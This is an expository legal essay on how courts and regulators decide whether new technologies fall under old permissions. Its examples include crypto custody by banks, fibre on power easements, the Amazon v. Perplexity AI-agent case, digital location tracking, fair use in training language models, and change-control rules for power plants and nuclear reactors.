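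The OCC's regulation on bank powers, *Activities and Operations*, now lists four factors for deciding whether an unlisted activity is part of banking:

- whether it is the "functional equivalent" or a "logical outgrowth" of a recognised banking activity
- whether it strengthens the bank by benefiting its customers or its business
- whether its risks are similar in nature to those that banks already take
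- whether states allow it for the banks they charter.

No single factor is decisive, and the weight of each varies by case. The OCC may also attach conditions. An activity that fails this test can still qualify as "incidental" if it is convenient or useful to another activity that counts as banking. The list grew out of the OCC's rules on banks' use of computers and the internet, revised in *Electronic Activities* (2002). As the law firm Reed Smith explained in *OCC updates playbook for activities and operations of national banks* (2021), the OCC turned the factors into a framework for all bank powers in December 2020. US credit unions, which are savings and loan cooperatives, work under a stricter version. *What is an incidental powers activity?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to meet all three tests of usefulness, functional equivalence or logical outgrowth, and similar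 risk, so strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another.

### Keeping crypto-assets for customers

A crypto-asset such as bitcoin is an entry in a record that many computers keep jointly. Whoever knows a secret number, called a cryptographic key, can transfer the asset, so a bank that looks after a customer's crypto-assets is looking after keys. In *Interpretive Letter #1170* (2020), the OCC concluded that national banks could provide this service. DLA Piper's *National banks may provide cryptocurrency custody services* (2020) quotes the OCC's description of the service as "an electronic corollary" of traditional safekeeping.

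The OCC extended the existing permission gradually. The National Bank Act lets banks accept "special deposits", particular objects that the bank must keep and return. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held that renting out safe-deposit boxes was virtually the same thing. According to its announcement of the letter, the OCC has accepted since 1998 that banks may keep electronic valuables. The ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported that the OCC relied on its earlier approval of banks holding encryption keys for customers, which is only a small step from holding the keys to crypto-assets.

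Most of the four factors favour the OCC's conclusion. Like the owner of a safe-deposit box, the customer wants something valuable kept safe from thieves and returned on request. The service can bring a bank fees and customers, and Wyoming had already authorised its own banks to offer it. Risk is the doubtful factor, because a burglar has to break into a vault and carry the contents away, while someone who copies a key can empty an account from another continent, usually with no way to reverse the transfer. But the test in the regulation is whether the risks are similar "in nature", and banks have always faced theft. This factor excludes a new type of risk, such as a car rental firm's exposure to the second-hand market, more readily than a familiar risk that has become much larger.

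The OCC dealt with that difficulty by changing its procedure. In November 2021, under a different acting Comptroller, it confirmed in Interpretive Letter 1179 that banks had the power to hold crypto-assets, but required each bank to notify its supervisor and wait for a written statement of non-objection before starting. It withdrew that requirement in Letter 1183 in March 2025. Two months later, it added in Letter 1184 that banks could buy and sell the assets in their custody on a customer's instructions and could hire other firms to help.

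Throughout these five years the OCC held that custody was within a bank's powers, but it changed its mind about whether a bank should have to show that it was ready. A regulator can therefore accept that a new method belongs to an old category and still review each company that adopts it. The letters also show why "logical outgrowth" is a weak limit. A regulator that compares each activity only with the one before may never find a difference large enough to stop at. Each activity in the letters closely resembled the last, yet a power to keep a customer's silver had grown into a power to trade bitcoin on the customer's orders.

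### Wires across other people's land

An easement is a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose. American power and telephone companies hold many of them, often granted generations ago by farmers or housing developers. Under the usual rule, which the American Law Institute set out in its Restatement of property law in 2000, the holder may change the manner and intensity of its use to take advantage of new technology, as long as it keeps to the easement's purpose and does not unreasonably damage the land or interfere with the owner's enjoyment of it. A power company can therefore replace its wires with better ones without asking the landowners again.

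Cable television tested the rule when cable companies wanted to hang their lines on existing poles. In Henley v. Continental Cablevision (1985), the easements on a Missouri housing estate dated from 1922 and covered electric, telephone and telegraph services. The utilities let a cable company share their poles, and the estate's trustees sued. The Missouri Court of Appeals ruled for the cable company, reasoning that it sent communications along a wire, as a telephone company does, and that one more wire on an existing pole added hardly any burden to the land. A California court reached the same result that year in Salvaty v. Falcon Cable Television, and described cable as part of the natural evolution of communications technology.

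Barfield v. Sho-Me Power Electric Cooperative (2017) also came from Missouri, but this time the landowners won. The rural electricity cooperative had strung fibre-optic cable along its power lines, partly for its own communications, and an affiliated company used the cable to sell telecommunications services to the public. Landowners whose easements mentioned only electricity brought a class action. They objected to the commercial service, not to the cooperative's use of the cable to run its power lines.

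The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, held that the commercial service was a trespass, even though the cable was already in place and sending customers' data through it made no difference to anyone's field. Selling telecommunications was a separate purpose from supplying electricity, and under Missouri law a company that uses an easement for a purpose outside the grant cannot defend itself by showing that it does no extra harm. A jury had awarded the landowners about $79 million, based on what the defendants had gained. The appeals court upheld the finding of trespass, but it thought the jury had used the wrong measure, so it set aside the award and sent the case back for a decision on damages.

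The two Missouri cases differ mostly because the grants were worded differently. The 1922 easements already included communication by wire, so cable television was a new method of doing something the owners had agreed to. Sho-Me's easements did not include communication for the public by any method.

The result in Barfield is defensible, since the original owners had agreed a price for power lines and might have asked for more if the deal had included a second business. But it could let any one of the thousands of landowners along a long fibre line hold up a service that did them no harm. In 2018 Missouri's legislature let rural electric cooperatives use their electricity easements for broadband.

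### Whose permission does an AI shopping agent need?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. At a customer's request, the Assistant can log in to the customer's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. The customer has the right to do these things themselves. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to include a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

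Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), she found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation.

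Another law firm, Jones Day, notes in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) that Chesney relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that, with users' consent, collected their messages and contacts from several social networks. Facebook told the company by letter to stop, but it carried on. The judges compared the company to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe-deposit box. If he arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, his friend's continuing permission to open the box doesn't let him back in. He also needs the bank's permission to enter.

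The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it pending Perplexity's appeal. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said that nobody wrote the 1986 Act with AI in mind, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

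On 4 August the court set the injunction aside. McCarthy (2026) quotes the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which refers to a person. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the person who gained access to Amazon was the customer, using the customer's own computer and Perplexity's tool. The judges distinguished Power Ventures on this ground. They added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who used an agent.

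Perplexity needed nobody's permission under the CFAA if it never entered Amazon's computers. The court did not hold that a customer's consent outweighs a platform's refusal. Amazon can still object to what its customers do, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

This makes the result depend heavily on technical design. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges left open whether they would treat an agent differently if it were more autonomous or communicated more directly with a website's servers. If two agents did the same shopping for the same customer, one running on the customer's laptop and the other in its maker's data centre, only the second might expose its maker to liability. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case in McCarthy's article,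 expects courts to look closely at how much each provider does for its users, and to find some responsible once they cross a line that nobody has yet defined. He recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats, even though it was the brokers who used it.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which "potentially destructive" agents enter their systems (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The day before, Amazon had started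 blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the contract claims succeed, a customer's permission will cover an agent only as far as their agreement with Amazon allows.

### Function, burden and consent

The courts in these cases used three tests. In the banking cases, they asked whether the new activity did the same job as an old one. In the cable television cases, they also asked whether it placed a greater burden on other people. In Power Ventures, the court asked whose consent the newcomer needed. The choice of test can decide the case. Comet, which finds and buys goods as a shopper would, easily passes a test of function but fails one that requires Amazon's consent. Sho-Me's fibre service placed no extra burden on the land,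 but it did a different job from supplying electricity.

A court applying a test of burden must decide which burdens count. The travel agents and car-leasing firms lost business to the banks, but that was not a legal reason to read the banks' powers narrowly. The risks that mattered were the bank's own. Some of Amazon's complaints resemble those of the travel agents, such as its objection that AI agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages. Perplexity has replied that the suit is really about protecting Amazon's advertising. Amazon's complaint that an agent may store customers' passwords is closer to a landowner's complaint about damage. A court that failed to distinguish the two kinds of complaint would let Amazon block competitors in the name of security.

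Consent is the right test where the law gives someone a right to exclude others, as it does a landowner, but it lets the owner refuse a harmless improvement for any reason, or charge for it. Function is a better test for a regulator such as the OCC, which can also consider risk and impose conditions, than for a court that can only say yes or no. A test of function alone also leaves out quantity. Ten million agents that check a price on Amazon every minute serve the same function as one agent that checks it twice a day, as its customer would have done, so only a test of burden would give Amazon grounds to object.

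## When more of the same becomes legally different

Courts sometimes hold that an activity has become different in kind only because people can now do much more of it, or do it much faster or more cheaply. An activity that changes only in scale may keep every feature it had before, unlike the digital editions in News Corp, which lacked features of a printed newspaper. For example, police learn where a car goes whether an officer follows it for an afternoon or a device tracks it for a month.

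The argument for treating the officer and the device differently has two premises and a conclusion:

- The law left people free to do something because time, labour and money kept it rare.
- A new technology removes those limits.
- The old freedom therefore does not carry over, and somebody has to decide afresh what to allow.

This means only that nobody can rely on the old permission, not that the activity should be banned. The hardest part is establishing why the law allowed the activity, because legislatures seldom record their reasons for leaving something alone. They may have been content to allow any amount of it. For example, a typist could produce letters several times faster than a clerk with a pen, but that was no reason to start licensing letter-writers.

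### Police tracking

American judges have developed the argument furthest in cases on police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officers carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Officers normally need a warrant for a search, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause. The Fourth Amendment does not require them to get permission for surveillance that is not a search. If a court rules that using a new tool is a search, police therefore normally need approval before using a tool they could otherwise have used freely.

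In United States v. Knotts (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed its signal as a car carried the drum from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. Leroy Knotts had warned that such a ruling would let the police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police ever adopted dragnet methods.

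Kyllo v. United States (2001) involved little information. Federal agents in Oregon pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house for a few minutes and saw that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court held that this was a search because the device revealed something about the inside of a home that agents could once have learned only by going in. The Court wanted to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was new, so it used that as its baseline rather than a list of police methods.

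Orin Kerr, a law professor, calls this approach equilibrium-adjustment and argues that it works in both directions. For example, when cars made it easy for suspects to drive away with evidence, the Court relaxed the warrant requirement for searching vehicles.

The Court considered long-term tracking in United States v. Jones (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a car used by Antoine Jones and recorded its movements for 28 days. Five justices ruled against the police because attaching the device was a physical trespass. Justice Samuel Alito, writing separately for four justices, would have relied on the length of the tracking instead. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of officers and several vehicles, so the police hardly ever did it,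 and people reasonably assumed that they would not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also accepted this reasoning, which gave it five votes.

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police had conducted a search when they obtained records of Timothy Carpenter's location from his mobile phone companies. The police were investigating a series of robberies, and the records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day. The Court reasoned that people carry their phones, unlike their cars, into homes, doctors' surgeries and political meetings. The companies also keep records on every customer, so the police can choose a suspect and then look back at where that person has been. The holding covered records spanning seven days or more and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period is a search.

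For six months in 2020, a contractor flew planes over Baltimore by day and photographed about 90 per cent of the city every second. Each person appeared as a single dot, but analysts could follow dots to and from the scene of a crime, and the images stayed on file for 45 days. In Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, held by eight votes to seven that the police could not use the images without a warrant. The city had pointed out that courts had long allowed officers to look down from aircraft, and that the planes could not track anyone at night. The majority replied that most people start and end the day at home, so analysts could join one day's track to the next. Judge Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, thought a city with more than 300 murders a year should be free to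 try the planes.

### Two hours near a bank

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered a much shorter period. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. More than three weeks later the police still had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History service, which logged the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google first gave them anonymous records for the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine of those users, including places outside that radius, and finally named three, including Okello Chatrie.

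Such a request is known as a geofence warrant. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The government argued that the police had not needed a warrant, because two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, pointed out that even a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private. She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far". The police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation in the 1967 wiretap case on which the modern test rests. An officer cannot know beforehand what the records will show, so the need for a warrant cannot depend on their contents. Kagan gave more weight to what the police could have taken, because they chose their two hours, with hindsight, from a record of everywhere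 Google's users had been. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

Alito dissented, although the majority relied on his opinion in Jones. He considered two hours the kind of brief tracking that earlier decisions had allowed. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could have tailed him for that long without a warrant.

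The answer depends on how one describes what the police did, much as the English cases on old statutes depended on how judges described an Act's purpose. One description is that the police followed a man for two hours, which is an old and fairly cheap technique. Another is that they found out three weeks later who had been near a building and where those people went next, which was close to impossible before phones kept records. The second description fits the facts better, because the police had nobody to follow on the day of the robbery.

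### Where to draw the line

Justice Anthony Kennedy had dissented in Carpenter, calling the majority's line "unprincipled and unworkable". He saw no reason seven days of records should need a warrant if six did not. He also noted that the police could still get a customer's bank records without a warrant, because a 1976 decision held that people give up their privacy in information they share with a bank. Those records can show which doctor someone sees and which church or party they support.

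The complaint about the number of days is not very strong. In a 1914 case about how close to a railway a landowner could safely stack flax, Justice Holmes conceded that his view depended on differences of degree, and added that "the whole law does so as soon as it is civilized". Cases can be clear on either side of a blurred boundary. Alito was sure in Jones that four weeks was too long, without knowing on which day it had become so. Courts can also choose a number when officials need one, even if nothing about the situation itself changes at that point. In 1991 the US Supreme Court decided that after an arrest without a warrant, a magistrate should generally review the grounds within 48 hours.

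A numerical limit does encourage people to work around it. In a footnote, Kagan considered a rule that let police get six hours of records without a warrant. She asked whether an officer could then request 6 a.m. to noon and 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether state and federal investigators would get six hours each. Her solution was to set no minimum. Police now normally need a warrant for a phone's location history, however short the period, because the test depends on what the database makes available to them, not on how much they take.

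Kennedy's point about bank records is harder to answer, and Alito pressed it again in Chatrie. He asked whether the police will now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. Those records can be as revealing as location records, and earlier detectives had no easy way to get them either. The majority replied with Carpenter's reasoning that location records are "qualitatively different" from bank records and that phone users do not share them in any ordinary sense. But it is nearly as hard to live without a bank card as without a phone. If the loss of practical limits is a good reason to protect location records, it seems an equally good reason to protect payment records, and the Court has not explained why the argument does not extend to them.

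Gorsuch would avoid questions of degree by relying on property. Google's terms described Location History as the user's own information and let the user edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it Chatrie's property. Looking through someone's property is a search however long it takes. Alito objected that a person doesn't own the fact that he was at a credit union one afternoon, and that Google had given the police a spreadsheet of such facts, not the underlying files. Ownership gives a clear line, but it would not have helped the people of Baltimore, who did not own the photographs taken from a plane.

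### Books, schoolchildren and language models

In the United States, a person may copy a protected work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Two federal judges in Northern California applied these factors to the training of language models in decisions two days apart in June 2025 (Skadden, *Fair Use and AI Training*, 2025). Both ruled that the training in their cases was fair use, but they disagreed about whether it matters how much a model can write.

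In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found the use of books to train Anthropic's Claude models "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of more than seven million pirated ones. The authors who sued had warned of a flood of competing works. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage new writing and does not protect authors from such competition.

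The law firm Fenwick notes in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* that there was no evidence of Claude producing infringing text, and that Alsup's view agreed with earlier Ninth Circuit decisions. In one, Sega v. Accolade (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games for Sega's console. The court held that this was fair use, even though the new games competed with Sega's.

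Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria addressed the comparison to schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. He thought that teaching children to write was "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the resulting harm market dilution. A flood of machine-made romance novels could crowd human-written ones out of the market even if none of them copied a particular novel. He expected famous authors to suffer less than unknown ones, and worried that the next Agatha Christie might never sell enough books to keep writing.

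Meta still won, because the authors barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, advises future plaintiffs to gather market evidence, particularly on dilution.

Alsup is right about why children may learn from books. Copyright protects an author's words but leaves ideas and style free for anyone to use, and nobody has suggested that lawmakers accepted this because learning to write takes years. Learning therefore isn't something the law allowed because it was rare. But a child who reads a library book doesn't copy it, while Anthropic and Meta made complete digital copies. They defended the copying as fair use, which requires courts to consider the effect on the market. Chhabria could therefore consider quantity under the statute itself, without any theory about why the law had tolerated something in the past.

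His argument also has a weak point, because it requires the authors' loss to come from the copying of their books. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write just as many romances, novelists would face much the same competition without any infringement.

Appeal courts have said little about this disagreement. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, so no appeal court reviewed Alsup's view of training. The writers suing Meta asked for an early appeal in June 2026, but only about Meta's downloads from pirate libraries, not the dilution ruling, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). On 8 July Chhabria told them to wait until the issue could be appealed with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey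 et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) page.

The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had built an AI search tool for lawyers using material derived from the headnotes on Westlaw, a legal database. Westlaw's editors write these headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. On 29 September, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete with it directly, so the use was not fair.

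Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed several differences between Ross's case and the authors' cases, including that Ross's tool was not generative. The judges also stressed that the tool was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling in other AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the developers of generative models should be worried (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

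The ruling doesn't help either side much on dilution, though. A single product that takes customers from Westlaw is an ordinary substitute, and courts have always counted that as harm. Chhabria was concerned about a mass of books, none of which substitutes for any particular novel.

### A million lawful acts a day

Suppose a model does only what a skilled person could lawfully do, but does it a million times a day. Whether the law still permits the work depends on the task. If the model translates business letters, it is hard to find a reason for permitting the work that no longer applies. Translators have always been free to take on as much work as they could manage, and that freedom did not depend on their being slow.

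It is more plausible that the law was lenient about compiling profiles of people because the work was slow. Given a name, the model might read court files, property registers, old news reports and public photographs, then report where the person lives, who their relatives are and what anyone has accused them of. In much of the United States a private citizen may do the same from public sources. There is a precedent in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee (1989), where the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, although the entries might all have been public somewhere. The Court saw a vast difference between papers scattered among courthouses around the country and a computerised summary in one place, because the scattering had given people what it called "practical obscurity".

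Assuming the limits are gone, it is still unclear whose acts to count. A company that orders a million profiles a day could keep watch on a city, as the Baltimore police could. If a million people each look up one prospective landlord, each has done something ordinary, and only the developer's total is large. Alsup and Chhabria differed partly over this. Alsup compared the model's output to the work of a generation of new writers, while Chhabria pictured one person with a machine. The surveillance cases offer little guidance because each involved a single police force or agency using the tool.

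A large total is also not necessarily a difference in kind. A million poor translations cause a million small losses, and contract law can deal with each one separately. The case for a new rule is stronger when the total does harm that no single instance does. For example, a month of sightings of a car outside a clinic can reveal an illness, even though one sighting may reveal nothing. Courts can look for this kind of harm, but this test does not set the number of instances required. Mistakes can also add up. A thousand human investigators will make different errors, but a model that confuses two people with the same name may repeat the error for every customer who asks about either of them.

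A legislature that wanted a new rule for profiles could try to restore the practical limits. Google did something similar in July 2025, when it moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A statute could cap how many profiles a customer may order in a day, which would stop a company from watching a whole city but still let a curious neighbour look someone up. Its drafters would have to decide whether to limit the rate at which each customer orders profiles or the total number the developer supplies, a choice that also arises in pollution law.

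## When a changed plant or aircraft needs fresh approval

Regulators expect owners to alter power stations and aircraft after approval, so they write change-control rules that set out which alterations need fresh approval. Drafting such a rule requires deciding how to measure an alteration. In American pollution law, for example, whether an altered plant needs fresh approval can depend on whether the rule measures its rate of emissions or its total emissions.

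### Boilers that run for longer

When Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in the 1970s, it put strict controls on new industrial plants but exempted most existing ones until they were modified. A modification is a physical change, or a change in how a plant operates, that increases the amount of a pollutant it emits. Duke Energy ran thirty coal-fired generating units in North and South Carolina. Between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned twenty-nine sets of boiler tubes so the units would last longer and could run more hours each day. It did not get permits for the work, and the federal government sued.

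Nobody claimed that the boilers emitted more per hour than before. Suppose a boiler emits one tonne of sulphur dioxide an hour but breaks down so often that it runs for only 5,000 hours a year. If a repair lets it run for 7,000 hours, its annual emissions rise from 5,000 tonnes to 7,000, even though its hourly rate stays the same.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured emissions by the hour in its regulations on technical standards for new and modified plants, but by the year in its regulations on construction permits, which protect areas where the air is still fairly clean. Congress had defined "modification" for the permits by referring to the definition for the standards, so the federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had to measure an increase the same way for both. Under that ruling, Duke's work on its plants did not count as a modification.

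In Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy (2007), the US Supreme Court set that ruling aside. Justice David Souter wrote that an agency may give the same statutory word different meanings in two programmes with different aims. The permit regulations were plainly based on annual emissions, and the lower court could not rewrite them to use hourly emissions.

The Court did not decide that annual totals are the better measure, and both measures have advantages. An engineer can test an hourly rate in a day, and the result depends mainly on the equipment. An annual total is closer to what people downwind breathe over the years, but it also depends on demand for electricity, so the company has to forecast it. The company also needs a baseline. Under rules from 2002, it may use average emissions over any 24 consecutive months in the previous five years for an electricity generator, or the previous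 ten for most other industrial plants. It can therefore choose a period when the plant was heavily used, which makes a later increase look smaller.

The company also makes the forecast itself, and if it predicts no significant increase, it can usually start work without a permit. Errors may take a long time to correct. Duke settled its case in 2015, fifteen years after the government sued, and by then it had shut most of the units the settlement covered.

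### Nuclear plants: a larger risk or a new one

An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the possible accidents and the harm each might do. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may alter the plant or its procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as long as the change does not affect the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. Otherwise, the operator must apply to amend the licence.

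The operator first checks whether the change could affect anything the safety analysis relies on. If so, it writes an evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for inspectors, distinguishes changes that need this written evaluation from those that need prior approval. The operator keeps the records and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the NRC usually learns of a change after it is made.

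Four of the criteria concern known risks. In the regulation's current text, published on the official eCFR website, they cover a change that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in any of these:

- how often an accident in the report is likely to happen
- how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

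The fifth criterion covers a change that could cause an accident "of a different type" from any in the report, and the sixth covers one that could cause a malfunction with a different result. The seventh protects the design limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. The eighth applies when the operator departs from the report's method of calculation. Without it, an operator could hide an increase in risk by calculating it another way.

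The rule has used the word "minimal" since 1999. Before then, operators needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", which, read literally, included any change that made an accident even slightly more likely. In a paper on the reform, NRC staff (1999) proposed deleting that term and letting operators make changes without approval if the increase in probability was minimal.

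Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 defines a "minimal" increase in the consequences of an accident as one that uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the radiation dose in the current analysis and the regulatory limit. If the analysis predicts a dose of 5 rem and the limit is 25, the gap is 20 and the operator may add 2. The next change starts from 7 rem, which leaves a gap of 18 and allows another 1.8. After *n* such changes the gap is 20 × 0.9ⁿ. Ten changes could bring the predicted dose to about 18 rem without any of them needing approval. That is still below the limit, and the guidance sets lower ceilings for some accidents, but most of the original safety margin would be gone.

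A change also needs approval if it could cause a different type of accident from those in the report. The new accident may be no worse, but nobody has analysed it, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The industry guidance counts only new accidents that are about as likely as those already in the report, because otherwise operators would have to consider every imaginable accident.

Software has made this part of the rule harder to apply. When an operator replaces several old analogue controllers with digital ones, each new controller may be more reliable than the one it replaces. But if they all run the same program, one mistake in it could make them fail together, a new possibility that the report does not cover. The NRC issued guidance on such replacements in 2018.

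The San Onofre plant in California shows what can go wrong when an operator judges its own change. Southern California Edison replaced the plant's four steam generators, which are heat exchangers full of thin tubes. Each new generator had 377 more tubes than the old ones and lacked their central support. Edison evaluated most of the design changes under 10 CFR 50.59 and concluded that they did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year's use, and inspectors found many others wearing away because they rubbed together. The manufacturer's computer model had wrongly predicted how steam would flow around the tubes. Edison closed both reactors permanently in 2013. A year later the NRC's inspector general reported that NRC inspectors had examined Edison's evaluation in 2009 and missed weaknesses in it.

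In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving operators more freedom, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators could show that an increase in risk was minimal by estimating how often the reactor core would be damaged or would release a large amount of radiation early in an accident. They could also change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking models. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC as saying this would allow "licensee-led evaluations". The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year. In late October the agency finalised a separate rule on using data from government test reactors. *Rule to Streamline Licensing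 for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order that led to both.

There is a good argument for the change to methods. The eighth criterion can force an operator to seek approval for a more accurate model simply because the report used an older one. But San Onofre's tubes failed after a faulty model had predicted they would be safe, so the change would rely heavily on how well the NRC examined each operator's checking programme.

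### What counts as a new practice in Britain

Under British radiation law, nobody may introduce a new "class or type of practice" until the government has found it justified, meaning that its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm it may do to health. A practice is any planned human activity that can increase people's exposure to radiation, such as running a reactor or X-raying luggage. The government assesses the kind of activity, and other regulators then decide whether a particular site or plant is safe.

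When the rules took effect in 2004, a class or type of practice was new if nobody in the United Kingdom had carried it out before 13 May 2000, the deadline for applying a European directive on radiation safety. After a later directive, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation (Amendment) Regulations 2018* moved the date to 6 February 2018. A class or type that the government has since justified is no longer new. Starting a new practice illegally before the cut-off does not make it an existing one.

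The date determines when a practice must have begun, but not how broadly to describe it. "Generating nuclear power" has been an existing practice in Britain since the 1950s. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), accepts that this is a very broad class, but adds that the benefits and harms of different reactor designs could differ so much that each design may need its own decision. The government can make a single decision for several designs if their technical differences do not greatly alter the balance of benefits and harms. English judges decide how broadly to describe an activity by looking for the purpose of an Act. Officials applying these regulations can use a more definite method, which is to compare the benefits and harms of one practice with those of another.

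Under *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, anyone may apply for a decision on a new class of practice, and the authority may act without an application. Anyone may also ask whether a practice is new or existing, and a Secretary of State (a senior government minister) decides. Since 2018, the person who decides has had to be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. The environment secretary took over decisions on nuclear power in 2020.

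The clearest rulings concern pressurised water reactors, which keep water under enough pressure to stop it boiling in the reactor. Britain has had one, Sizewell B, since 1995. Even so, The Gazette's *Notice of a Determination on Class or Type of Practice* (2009) announced that two newer pressurised water designs, the French EPR and the American AP1000, each belonged to a new class. It announced the same for two other water-cooled designs. The government justified the EPR and the AP1000 in 2010.

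The government made a similar ruling in March 2026 on a smaller pressurised water reactor from Rolls-Royce. About a fifth of consultation respondents thought the reactor was an existing practice, and many of those who disagreed with the government or were unsure pointed to its similarity to existing reactors. The environment secretary's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* treats the reactor as new because no small modular reactor operates in Britain and because its design differs from those of the large reactors already justified.

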